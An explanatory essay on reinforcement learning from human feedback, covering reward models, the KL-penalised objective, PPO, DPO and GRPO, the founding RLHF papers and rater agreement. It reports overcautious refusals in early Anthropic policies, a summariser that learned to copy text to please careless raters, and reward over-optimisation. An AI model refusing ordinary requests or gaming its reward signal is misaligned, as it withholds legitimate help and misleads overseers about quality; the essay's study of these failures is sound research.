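# Reinforcement learning from human feedback as the baseline for learning from language feedback

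## How comparisons between answers train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any answer a score. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. The method suits tasks such as summarising a text or giving helpful advice, where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one.

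In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace RLHF to two independent papers of 2011, which replaced hand-written numerical rewards with people's preferences between behaviours. Early researchers used the method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and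 on tasks whose results a program can check.

RLHF is also the baseline for some newer methods that train on written comments, in which a rater explains what is wrong with an answer. Their developers report that these methods need less data or reach better results than RLHF. These claims depend on what the developers ran as RLHF, and often they ran a substitute that needs fewer resources. Judging the claims requires knowing fairly exactly how RLHF uses a rater's choice between answers.

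### From predicting text to following instructions

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To produce a response, it draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a rule is called a policy.

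A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train the model, engineers choose a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. They compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each parameter, and adjust all the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. They repeat this many thousands of times.

Pretraining applies this procedure to text from the web, with a loss that is large when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The resulting model is fluent but does not behave like an assistant. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The output names George W. Bush, then continues with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, built from the same pretrained model, gives a two-sentence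 answer.

Supervised fine-tuning makes the first part of that change. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to predict the demonstrations token by token, on about 13,000 prompts. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and only the text is different. Stiennon and colleagues argue for going beyond this stage partly because the loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym from the demonstrator's. The fine-tuned model becomes the starting policy for the later stages, and engineers keep a frozen copy of it, called the reference model.

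### Fitting a reward model to the raters' choices

The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each of a new set of prompts, and raters judge them. Stiennon and colleagues showed their raters two summaries at a time. Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine responses and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each task yielded between 6 and 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted (it memorised its training examples at the expense of new ones) within a single pass. They had to process all the comparisons from one prompt together. Claims about data efficiency therefore depend on whether a paper counts comparisons or rankings, since the same work by raters gives very different totals.

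The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a new last layer, which turns the model's internal state into a single number instead of token probabilities. The reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and the number it returns, $r(x,y)$, is the reward for the whole response.

Raters never supply such numbers, so fitting the model requires an assumption that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a positive strength and sets the chance that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 at strength 1 divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ turns this into a function of the difference between the scores:

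$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the scores are equal. The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater actually made. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one,

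$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected response 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability of the rater's choice is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. A gradient step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one, both with a weight of $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$. If the rater had picked the other response, the predicted probability of that choice would have been 0.31, the loss 1.17 and the weight 0.69. Training therefore changes the scores most when they contradict the rater's choice, and very little when the chosen response already scores much higher than the rejected one.

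The formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same probability, loss and gradient as scores of 1.2 and 0.4. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt changes none of these, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary and a score of 3 on one prompt does not mean the same as a score of 3 on another. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Zhao also treats the logistic formula as a local approximation, because real labels reflect fatigue, ambiguity and disagreement about values, and even clean labels leave much about the rater's reasons undetermined.

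### The objective and its exact solution

With the reward model fixed, the policy $\pi$ can train on its scores. The standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The expectation in front is the average reward of the responses the policy writes. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. To compute it, one draws responses from the policy, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and averages. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

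Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps the responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. Without the penalty, the policy tends towards over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work:

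$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by the total $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one. Zhao proves it by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to that sum. This gives $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = r/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response, and taking exponentials of both sides gives the formula.

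Consider a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C, and let $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The products sum to 2.79, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. C had the lowest probability and now has the highest, but A and B keep some probability. The new policy is the best compromise between reward and penalty. Its average reward is 1.35 and its KL divergence is 0.32, so the objective is 1.03. Staying at the reference model would give 0.70, because the average reward is 0.70 and the penalty is zero. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39.

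Two runs of RLHF on the same comparisons can produce very different policies if they use different values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 10$, the probabilities become about 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23, close to those of the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of C is more than 99.9 per cent. A trial that tunes its own method but leaves $\beta$ at a default is therefore not a fair test of RLHF.

### How a policy gradient uses the score

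The exact solution cannot be computed in practice for a real language model, because computing $Z(x)$ requires scoring every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{225}$ different texts of 48 tokens, the length limit in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues. The gradient also cannot pass backwards from the reward model into the policy in the usual way, because the policy samples discrete tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids both problems by sampling responses and adjusting their probabilities according to their scores.

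The basic method is the policy gradient. For a sampled response $y$ with reward $R$, it changes the parameters $\theta$ by an amount proportional to

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The factor $(R-b)$ sets how far they move and whether they move along that direction or against it. Lambert derives the rule from the identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the gradient of the average reward into an average over sampled responses. A computer can estimate that average from a batch of samples. Here is one update on the example above.

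1. The policy, still identical to the reference model, draws a response. Suppose it draws C, which happens one time in five.
2. The reward model scores C at 2. The training program subtracts the KL cost, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is zero so far because the two models agree.
3. The program subtracts the variance-reduction term $b$, an estimate of what the policy earns on this prompt on average. Here that is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$. The remainder, 1.3, is the advantage of C.
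4. The program computes the direction that makes C more likely and moves the parameters along it, by the advantage times a small step size.

If each response has one adjustable parameter and the step size is 0.1, C's probability rises from 0.200 to 0.227, while A's falls from 0.500 to 0.479 and B's from 0.300 to 0.295. If the policy had drawn A instead, the advantage would have been $-0.7$ and A's probability would have fallen to 0.487. Without the variance-reduction term, drawing A would have changed nothing, because A's reward is 0. The term makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

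As C gains probability, its KL penalty grows. After the single step above, C's reward minus the penalty is 1.87 instead of 2. At the exact solution, the reward minus the penalty is 1.03 for each of A, B and C, so no response has an advantage and the policy stops changing.

In a real model, the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. In the simplest version of the method, every term in that sum is multiplied by the same advantage. If a summary with one false clause and two good ones receives a single low score, the update makes all three clauses less likely. The good clauses become likely again only because they also appear in other, better summaries. Advocates of written comments often point out that a single score doesn't distinguish the good clauses from the false one.

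Stiennon, Ouyang and their colleagues all used a more elaborate algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It reuses each batch of responses for several updates, which saves sampling but carries the risk that the policy moves too far on stale data. The paper that introduced it, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits the movement by clipping. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the batch, and let $A$ be the advantage. PPO maximises

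$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage stops improving the objective once that probability has grown by a fifth, and lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage stops improving it once that probability has shrunk by a fifth. Taking the smaller of the two terms means that clipping never blocks the correction of a mistake. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, the unclipped term still applies and pushes its probability back down.

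PPO also estimates an advantage for every token, using a value model that predicts the final reward from the prompt and the response so far. A token gets a positive advantage if the predicted reward rises after it, so in principle the value model can sensibly divide one score among the tokens of a long response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, points out that it is hard to train a value model to be accurate at every token because the reward model usually scores only the last one.

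PPO uses four models at once. The policy and the value model change during training, while the reference model and the reward model stay frozen. In the summarisation work, the policy, reward model and value model were all the same size. Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly because training larger ones could be unstable, and they initialised the value model with the reward model's parameters. Raters take no part in this stage, so its expense comes from computing and engineering. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

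### Three common substitutes: best-of-N, DPO and GRPO

PPO's resource demands explain why many later trials compare their methods with something simpler and still call it RLHF. The simplest substitute is best-of-N, which involves no reinforcement learning. The policy writes $N$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. In the example with A, B and C, best-of-4 returns C if any of the four draws produces it, which happens 59 per cent of the time. It returns B 35 per cent of the time and A 6 per cent. These shares are close to the exact solution at $\beta = 1$, and increasing $N$ has much the same effect as reducing $\beta$. However, the policy never improves, and every answer takes $N$ times as much computation to produce. Lambert describes a similar method, rejection sampling, which then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring responses. A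 trial that uses best-of-N as its baseline tests the reward model but not the PPO stage.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the training of the policy and drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the exact solution also works backwards: given the optimal policy, one can solve for the reward, $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The troublesome $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference that the Bradley–Terry formula uses. In the example, C went from 0.20 to 0.53 and A from 0.50 to 0.18; the two log ratios differ by exactly 2, which is the difference between their rewards. Let $s(y)$ stand for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reward that the policy in training implies for a response $y$. Putting $s$ where the reward model's score used to stand gives a loss that applies to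 the policy directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

Each update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, weighted by one minus the predicted probability, as in the reward model's loss. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model could degenerate. DPO requires only the policy and the reference model. Its main difference in behaviour from PPO is that the policy generates no responses during training. PPO generates new responses and scores them, while DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset, which often come from another model. The two methods are mathematically equivalent at the optimum under ideal conditions, but not necessarily on a finite set of comparisons.

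Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is similar to PPO but drops the value model. For each prompt the policy writes a group of responses, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses score 0, 1, 1 and 2, their advantages are $-1.41$, 0, 0 and 1.41, and every token in a response gets that response's advantage. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 and moved the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says DeepSeek used GRPO for its general-purpose V3 model to avoid needing a value model, which is typically as large as the policy. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that, on tasks with right and wrong answers, the policy learns nothing from a prompt when every response in the group succeeds or every one fails, because all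 the advantages are zero. In such tasks the reward often comes from a program that checks the answer instead of a reward model. Training then involves no human judgement, so a comparison with GRPO is a comparison with scalar rewards in general rather than with RLHF specifically.

### Where the comparisons come from

Each of these algorithms can be used in offline or online RLHF. In offline RLHF, raters compare responses from the starting model only, and the policy trains on that fixed collection. In online RLHF, raters keep comparing the policy's responses as it changes, and the reward model also learns from the new comparisons. PPO always samples fresh responses from the current policy, but the run is still offline in this sense if the reward model that scores them learned only from the starting model's responses.

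Papers use "online" and "offline" differently. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline, but they alternated between sending large batches of summaries to raters and retraining on all the data collected so far. The batches included summaries from the current policy, so by the definition here this is a slow form of online RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop that could run indefinitely, but most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO. Kaufmann and colleagues include only interactive, online learning in their survey, which shows how far practice with language models has moved from the older research on control and robotics.

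Online collection is preferable because a policy in training writes things its raters have never seen. In the three-response example, C accounted for a fifth of the starting model's output and more than half of the trained policy's. If few comparisons involved C, the reward model's score for it is mostly extrapolation. *DeepSeekMath* tried an automated remedy, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest samples mixed with 10 per cent of older data. A trial that tests written comments on a model's newest responses against comparisons of old ones changes both the form and the freshness of the feedback, so a better result may owe as much to the freshness as to the form.

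### Language feedback

Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post that shows the difference in form. A 20-year-old man is going on his first ever date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. He and a girl he met will cycle to the beach. He is nervous and excited, and he asks what to bring and what to do. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified". A reader who saw only that summary would think that a long relationship had just ended. A model trained with RLHF wrote that he is going on his first ever date, cycling to the beach and feeling a bit nervous.

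Suppose a rater compares the two summaries and chooses the rival. The record consists of the post, the summaries and the choice. Training raises the reward model's score for the rival and lowers its score for the man's own summary, but nothing in the record links the choice to the misleading phrase about three years. The rater might equally have disliked the word "terrified" or the omission of the bicycles. Over thousands of comparisons, a reward model can learn that summaries which distort the facts tend to lose, but it has to infer this from which summaries win and lose.

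Suppose the rater sees only the man's summary and writes, "This is his first date ever, not his first since a long relationship. He is nervous, not terrified, and they are cycling there." This is language feedback, a written comment describing what is wrong with a response or how to improve it. The rater does not need a second response for comparison, and here identifies three faults and corrects each one. But the comment contains no number for the policy gradient to multiply, and it does not show whether this summary is better or worse than another flawed one. Kaufmann and colleagues count natural language among the kinds of feedback that RLHF can use, but papers that compare RLHF with learning from language feedback almost always use "RLHF" to mean learning from comparisons.

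To train on such comments, a method must first convert them into a form that a loss function can use. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) does this by giving a language model the prompt, the original response and the comment, and having it write several refined versions of the response. A scoring function selects the refinement that best incorporates the comment, and the model is then fine-tuned on the selected refinements, as it would be on human demonstrations. The method therefore still ranks responses, but without needing a human rater to do so. It also relies on a model that can act on the feedback. In a test where the feedback asked for offensive words to be removed from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, while the next largest, with about 6.7 billion, succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time.

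## Trials with human raters that made RLHF the standard method

Five papers published between 2017 and 2022 established RLHF as a practical method. Raters compared outputs on tasks ranging from simulated robotics to open-ended conversation, and none of the papers trained a model on written comments. Three also trained a supervised model on human-written answers, so readers can estimate how much training on comparisons improved on imitation alone.

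### Robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train programs on tasks that people cannot easily demonstrate. Raters watched two video clips of a program's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one that came closer to a goal described in a sentence or two. Raters received clips of the program's latest behaviour throughout training, so this was already online RLHF.

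The researchers first used tasks that already had a numerical reward, which they hid from the policy and used only to measure the result. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons per task brought the policy close to the level of one trained on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons each. On Qbert, the policy trained by human raters never learned to beat the first level. On the driving game Enduro, it did better than the same algorithm trained on the real score. This is because a policy that drives at random seldom overtakes anyone and so seldom scores, whereas the raters gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences could be due to chance.

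In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. The task had no built-in reward. The researchers supplied the comparisons themselves, so the figure applies to raters who knew exactly what they wanted.

The experiments had no supervised stage, so the policy began with random behaviour. The researchers also altered the tasks so that the end of an episode, for example when a robot fell over, no longer revealed the goal. Everything the policy learned about the goal therefore came from the raters, who took three to five seconds per comparison. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would gain little. That was reasonable for two-second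 clips, but judging a piece of writing takes much longer.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to a language model, the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Their raters picked the best of four responses. 5,000 choices were enough to make the model continue stories in a happier or more vividly descriptive style. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description. Using 20,000 choices brought no clear improvement.

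The method seemed to work even better for summarising Reddit posts. After the model was trained on 60,000 choices, raters preferred its summaries to those of a supervised model of the same size 97 per cent of the time, and to the Reddit users' summaries of their own posts 96 per cent of the time. However, the model copied 71 per cent of its sentences whole from the post, and raters slightly preferred an even cruder method that returned the post's first three sentences.

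The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but did not mention copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model and found that 26 from the RLHF model were accurate, compared with 8 from the supervised model, which paraphrased badly and often swapped names. They suspected that many raters judged summaries mainly by whether the text was copied, because that is quick to check. New choices were also used in training immediately, so the reward model had already learned from careless raters by the time the researchers identified them. Another RLHF model, which started from the supervised model, copied only 6 per cent of its sentences, but raters preferred the model that copied more 80 per cent of the time. The comparisons had trained the model to please these raters, who were not judging what the researchers cared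 about.

Several of the same researchers then repeated the task with larger models, of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and supervised the raters more strictly. Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, each rater had to write down what each summary seemed to say, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would have missed. The rater then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better, but the team trained the reward model only on which summary the rater preferred. Collecting the 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours, so each must have taken nearly two minutes or more on average. Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days (GPUs are the chips used to train these models).

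The supervised models in this study imitated the Reddit users' own summaries. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the users' 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times as large and about 70 per cent for the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model. Part of the RLHF models' advantage came from writing longer summaries within the permitted 24 to 48 tokens. Length explained about a third of the gap between the RLHF and supervised models at 6.7 billion parameters, and correcting for it lowered the 70 per cent to about 65. In a separate test of overall quality, raters gave the larger RLHF model's summaries full marks 45 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model's and 23 per cent for the users'.

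In this case, training on comparisons produced a model that wrote better summaries than the Reddit users it had first imitated. Imitation alone has trouble doing this because the supervised loss rewards a model for reproducing every example, including the poor ones. But the Reddit users were unpaid and often careless, so their summaries were fairly easy to improve on. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have paid people to write good summaries for as many hours as the raters spent comparing, and that they could not afford it. Their result shows that 65,000 careful comparisons can greatly improve a model trained on free, uneven examples, but not whether spending the same money on good examples would have improved it more.

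Their data also suggest that extra comparisons bring diminishing returns. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The researchers also observed over-optimisation when they optimised harder against an earlier reward model. Raters liked the summaries less, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to the raters' preferences.

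### General assistants

Ouyang and colleagues moved from a single task to the requests OpenAI's customers typed into its models. About 4 per cent of these requests were for summaries, and nearly half were for open-ended writing. In addition to the demonstrations, the contractors ranked responses to about 33,000 prompts. In the most quoted result, raters preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is a striking result for the whole process, but it cannot show what the comparisons contributed, because GPT-3 was trained on neither demonstrations nor comparisons.

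The comparison with the supervised model is more informative. Among models with 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of cases and to the supervised model in 73 per cent. The Bradley–Terry model turns a win rate $p$ into a difference between scores, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is 1.7 for the first figure and 1.0 for the second. On this arithmetic, training on demonstrations added about 0.7 to GPT-3's score and training on comparisons added about 1.0. This split is rough, because the formula doesn't fit all the results. Raters preferred InstructGPT in 71 per cent of cases to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen set of examples in its prompt. That would put GPT-3 with examples slightly above the supervised model, but the raters' overall ranking had it below.

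The supervised model was a fairly strong baseline, since the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose which version of it to keep. Raters who had supplied none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT, which is some protection against the problem Ziegler's team had. The reinforcement learning stage used about twelve times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning, but less than 2 per cent of what GPT-3's pretraining had used. It also lowered performance on several public tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary next-token training into the PPO updates. As in the summarisation work, though, the RLHF model used far more human labour than the supervised one, and nobody tested what spending the same extra labour on more demonstrations would have achieved.

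A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic left out the human-written answers in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They started from a 52-billion-parameter model trained to respond as if a set of sample dialogues preceded every conversation, a step they liken to simple prompting. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and chose between two replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. They made about 162,000 comparisons, including about 118,000 on helpfulness.

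The comparisons came in three batches. The first compared replies from the starting model. For the second, an early reward model usually picked the best of 16 samples to show the crowdworkers. The third used replies from RLHF policies, which the team retrained and redeployed to the crowdworkers roughly every week for about five weeks. The team wanted more comparisons between high-scoring replies, where the reward models were least reliable. Crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on a mixture of all three batches to one trained on the same number of comparisons from the first batch alone, though the crowdworkers had probably improved in the meantime.

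Because there was no supervised stage, the improvement over the starting model came from comparisons. Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to play the assistant, and crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to theirs about 57 per cent of the time. The researchers do not think this figure represents performance on real tasks, but it is the only result in the five papers that compares RLHF with professional writers' answers.

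Early policies in this project answered almost any sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling mildly unhappy users to seek therapy. Bai and colleagues traced the problem to how they had collected the data. Crowdworkers always chose the more harmful reply, and the conversation continued from there. The model could therefore learn from the comparisons what to avoid, but they contained few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. A flat refusal scored well and was easy to learn. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they proposed that crowdworkers choose the best reply instead of the worst in future work.

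By this point, RLHF referred to procedures that differed considerably. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, at 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. Stiennon and colleagues had used 0.05, fifty times as much, with a reward model whose scores have the same meaning. The effect of RLHF also depended on model size. It made Anthropic's smaller models worse on standard language tests but improved the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained no worked examples. A trial that runs its RLHF baseline only on a small model could therefore give a misleading picture of the method.

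### How RLHF became the usual baseline

Before these papers, the usual way to use human effort on a language task was to collect good answers and train a model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning. RLHF beat that method on summaries and again on customers' requests. After 2022, developers of a new form of feedback had to show an advantage over RLHF, the established way to learn from comparisons, and not only over supervised fine-tuning.

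Data released with the papers also made such a test affordable. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, and Bai and colleagues released their helpfulness data, so a later team could train a reward model on either set without hiring raters. The summarisation task was also easy to reuse. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the model that judges summaries uses a prompt adapted from Stiennon's. Within months of its own RLHF paper, Anthropic trained RLHF policies on human feedback "as a point of comparison" for *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaces human judgements of harmfulness with a model's.

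Earlier work on summaries relied on ROUGE, an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their raters about 57 per cent of the time on pairs of summaries from supervised models, and about 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from an RLHF model. A win rate needs no reference answer and can compare any two systems that respond to the same prompts, regardless of how they were trained.

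Win rates against a shared opponent also allow two systems to be compared indirectly. In the 2019 experiment, raters preferred the copying model's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 96 per cent of the time, and preferred the first three sentences of the post to the users' summaries 97 per cent of the time. These rates put the model 3.18 and the first three sentences 3.48 above the users' summaries in Bradley–Terry score. The difference of 0.30 implies that the model should beat the first three sentences about 43 per cent of the time. When raters compared the two directly, the model won 45 per cent of the time.

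Win rates can be compared only when the raters and the prompts stay the same. In 2019 the RLHF model beat Reddit users' summaries 96 per cent of the time, but in 2020 a much larger and more carefully trained model beat them only about 70 per cent of the time. The most likely explanation is that the later raters were stricter and the researchers had filtered out the worst of the users' summaries. Comparing a new method's win rate with one from an older paper is therefore of little use. The method's developers have to run RLHF themselves, with the same raters.

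Win rate also suits RLHF particularly well, because the reward model is trained to predict which of two outputs a rater will prefer. Suppose a written comment leads a model to correct a date in an otherwise mediocre summary. The correction affects the win rate only if it changes which summary the rater prefers overall. Stiennon and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also asking raters to mark accuracy, coverage and coherence separately, but later papers could adopt win rate without those marks.

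### Unequal effort

None of the five papers varied the form of the feedback while holding the raters' effort fixed. Christiano and colleagues came closest, with an experiment that replaced comparisons between clips with each clip's true total reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, neither form was consistently better. But a program supplied both kinds of feedback, so neither took any of the raters' time. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, and Ziegler and colleagues reported the same difficulty with scores in their early trials. That is a good reason to prefer comparisons to scores, but it does not show whether comparisons are better than written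 comments.

The number of comparisons is also a poor measure of effort. Comparing two Reddit summaries took far longer than comparing two robot clips, and the rater spent some of that time writing. If 100 comments worked as well as 1,000 comparisons, the saving in labour could be large or nonexistent, depending on how long each comment and each comparison took.

The raters in these experiments also gave more information than the training used. Those who judged the Reddit summaries wrote interpretations and rated their confidence, and Anthropic's crowdworkers indicated how strongly they preferred a reply. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and treated all the others as equal. How much a model could have learned from the extra information is unknown.

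Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and proposed edits and written critiques as alternatives. Stiennon and colleagues had also suggested that raters might edit summaries or explain their choices. A direct test of comparisons against written comments would give one group of raters a fixed number of hours to compare answers and another group the same number of hours to write comments. Researchers would train the same starting model on each set of feedback, and a third group would judge the results without knowing which feedback each model was trained on.

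## What records of raters and of deployed systems show

Without such a direct test, critics of comparisons have relied mostly on observations of how often raters disagree, what their judgements cost, which irrelevant qualities they reward, and what happened when a company trained a product on its users' approval.

### How often raters agree

Two people who judge the same pair of answers usually agree between two thirds and three quarters of the time, compared with half if they chose at random. The raters whom Stiennon and colleagues carefully trained agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time, and the researchers who wrote the instructions agreed among themselves hardly more often. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6 per cent agreement among the raters who supplied their training data, and 77.3 per cent among a second group whom they had not screened. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of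 how well models follow instructions, four raters judged every pair and agreed 67.0 per cent of the time on average, with a range from 59.5 to 74.3 across 11 kinds of task.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected both comparisons and written comments on Reddit summaries. Their raters agreed with one another 70.0 per cent of the time and with the researchers 81.0 per cent. Both figures come from 17 raters who judged the same 10 posts, so a different choice of posts could have changed the figures considerably.

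| Feedback | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers and raters | 38% | 25% |
| Pairs of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with each other | 72% | 50% |
| Pairs of summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 50% |
| Customers' requests, Ouyang and colleagues | Training raters with each other | 72.6% | 50% |
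| Pairs of summaries, Scheurer and colleagues | Raters with each other | 70.0% | 50% |
| Pairs of summaries, Scheurer and colleagues | Researchers and raters | 81.0% | 50% |

A simple model accounts for the gap between the raters' 70 per cent agreement with one another and their 81 per cent agreement with the researchers. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each rater independently picks it with probability $q$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong, so they agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. If the researchers' choices were right, then $q = 0.81$ and the raters should have agreed with one another about 69 per cent of the time, which is close to what Scheurer's team found.

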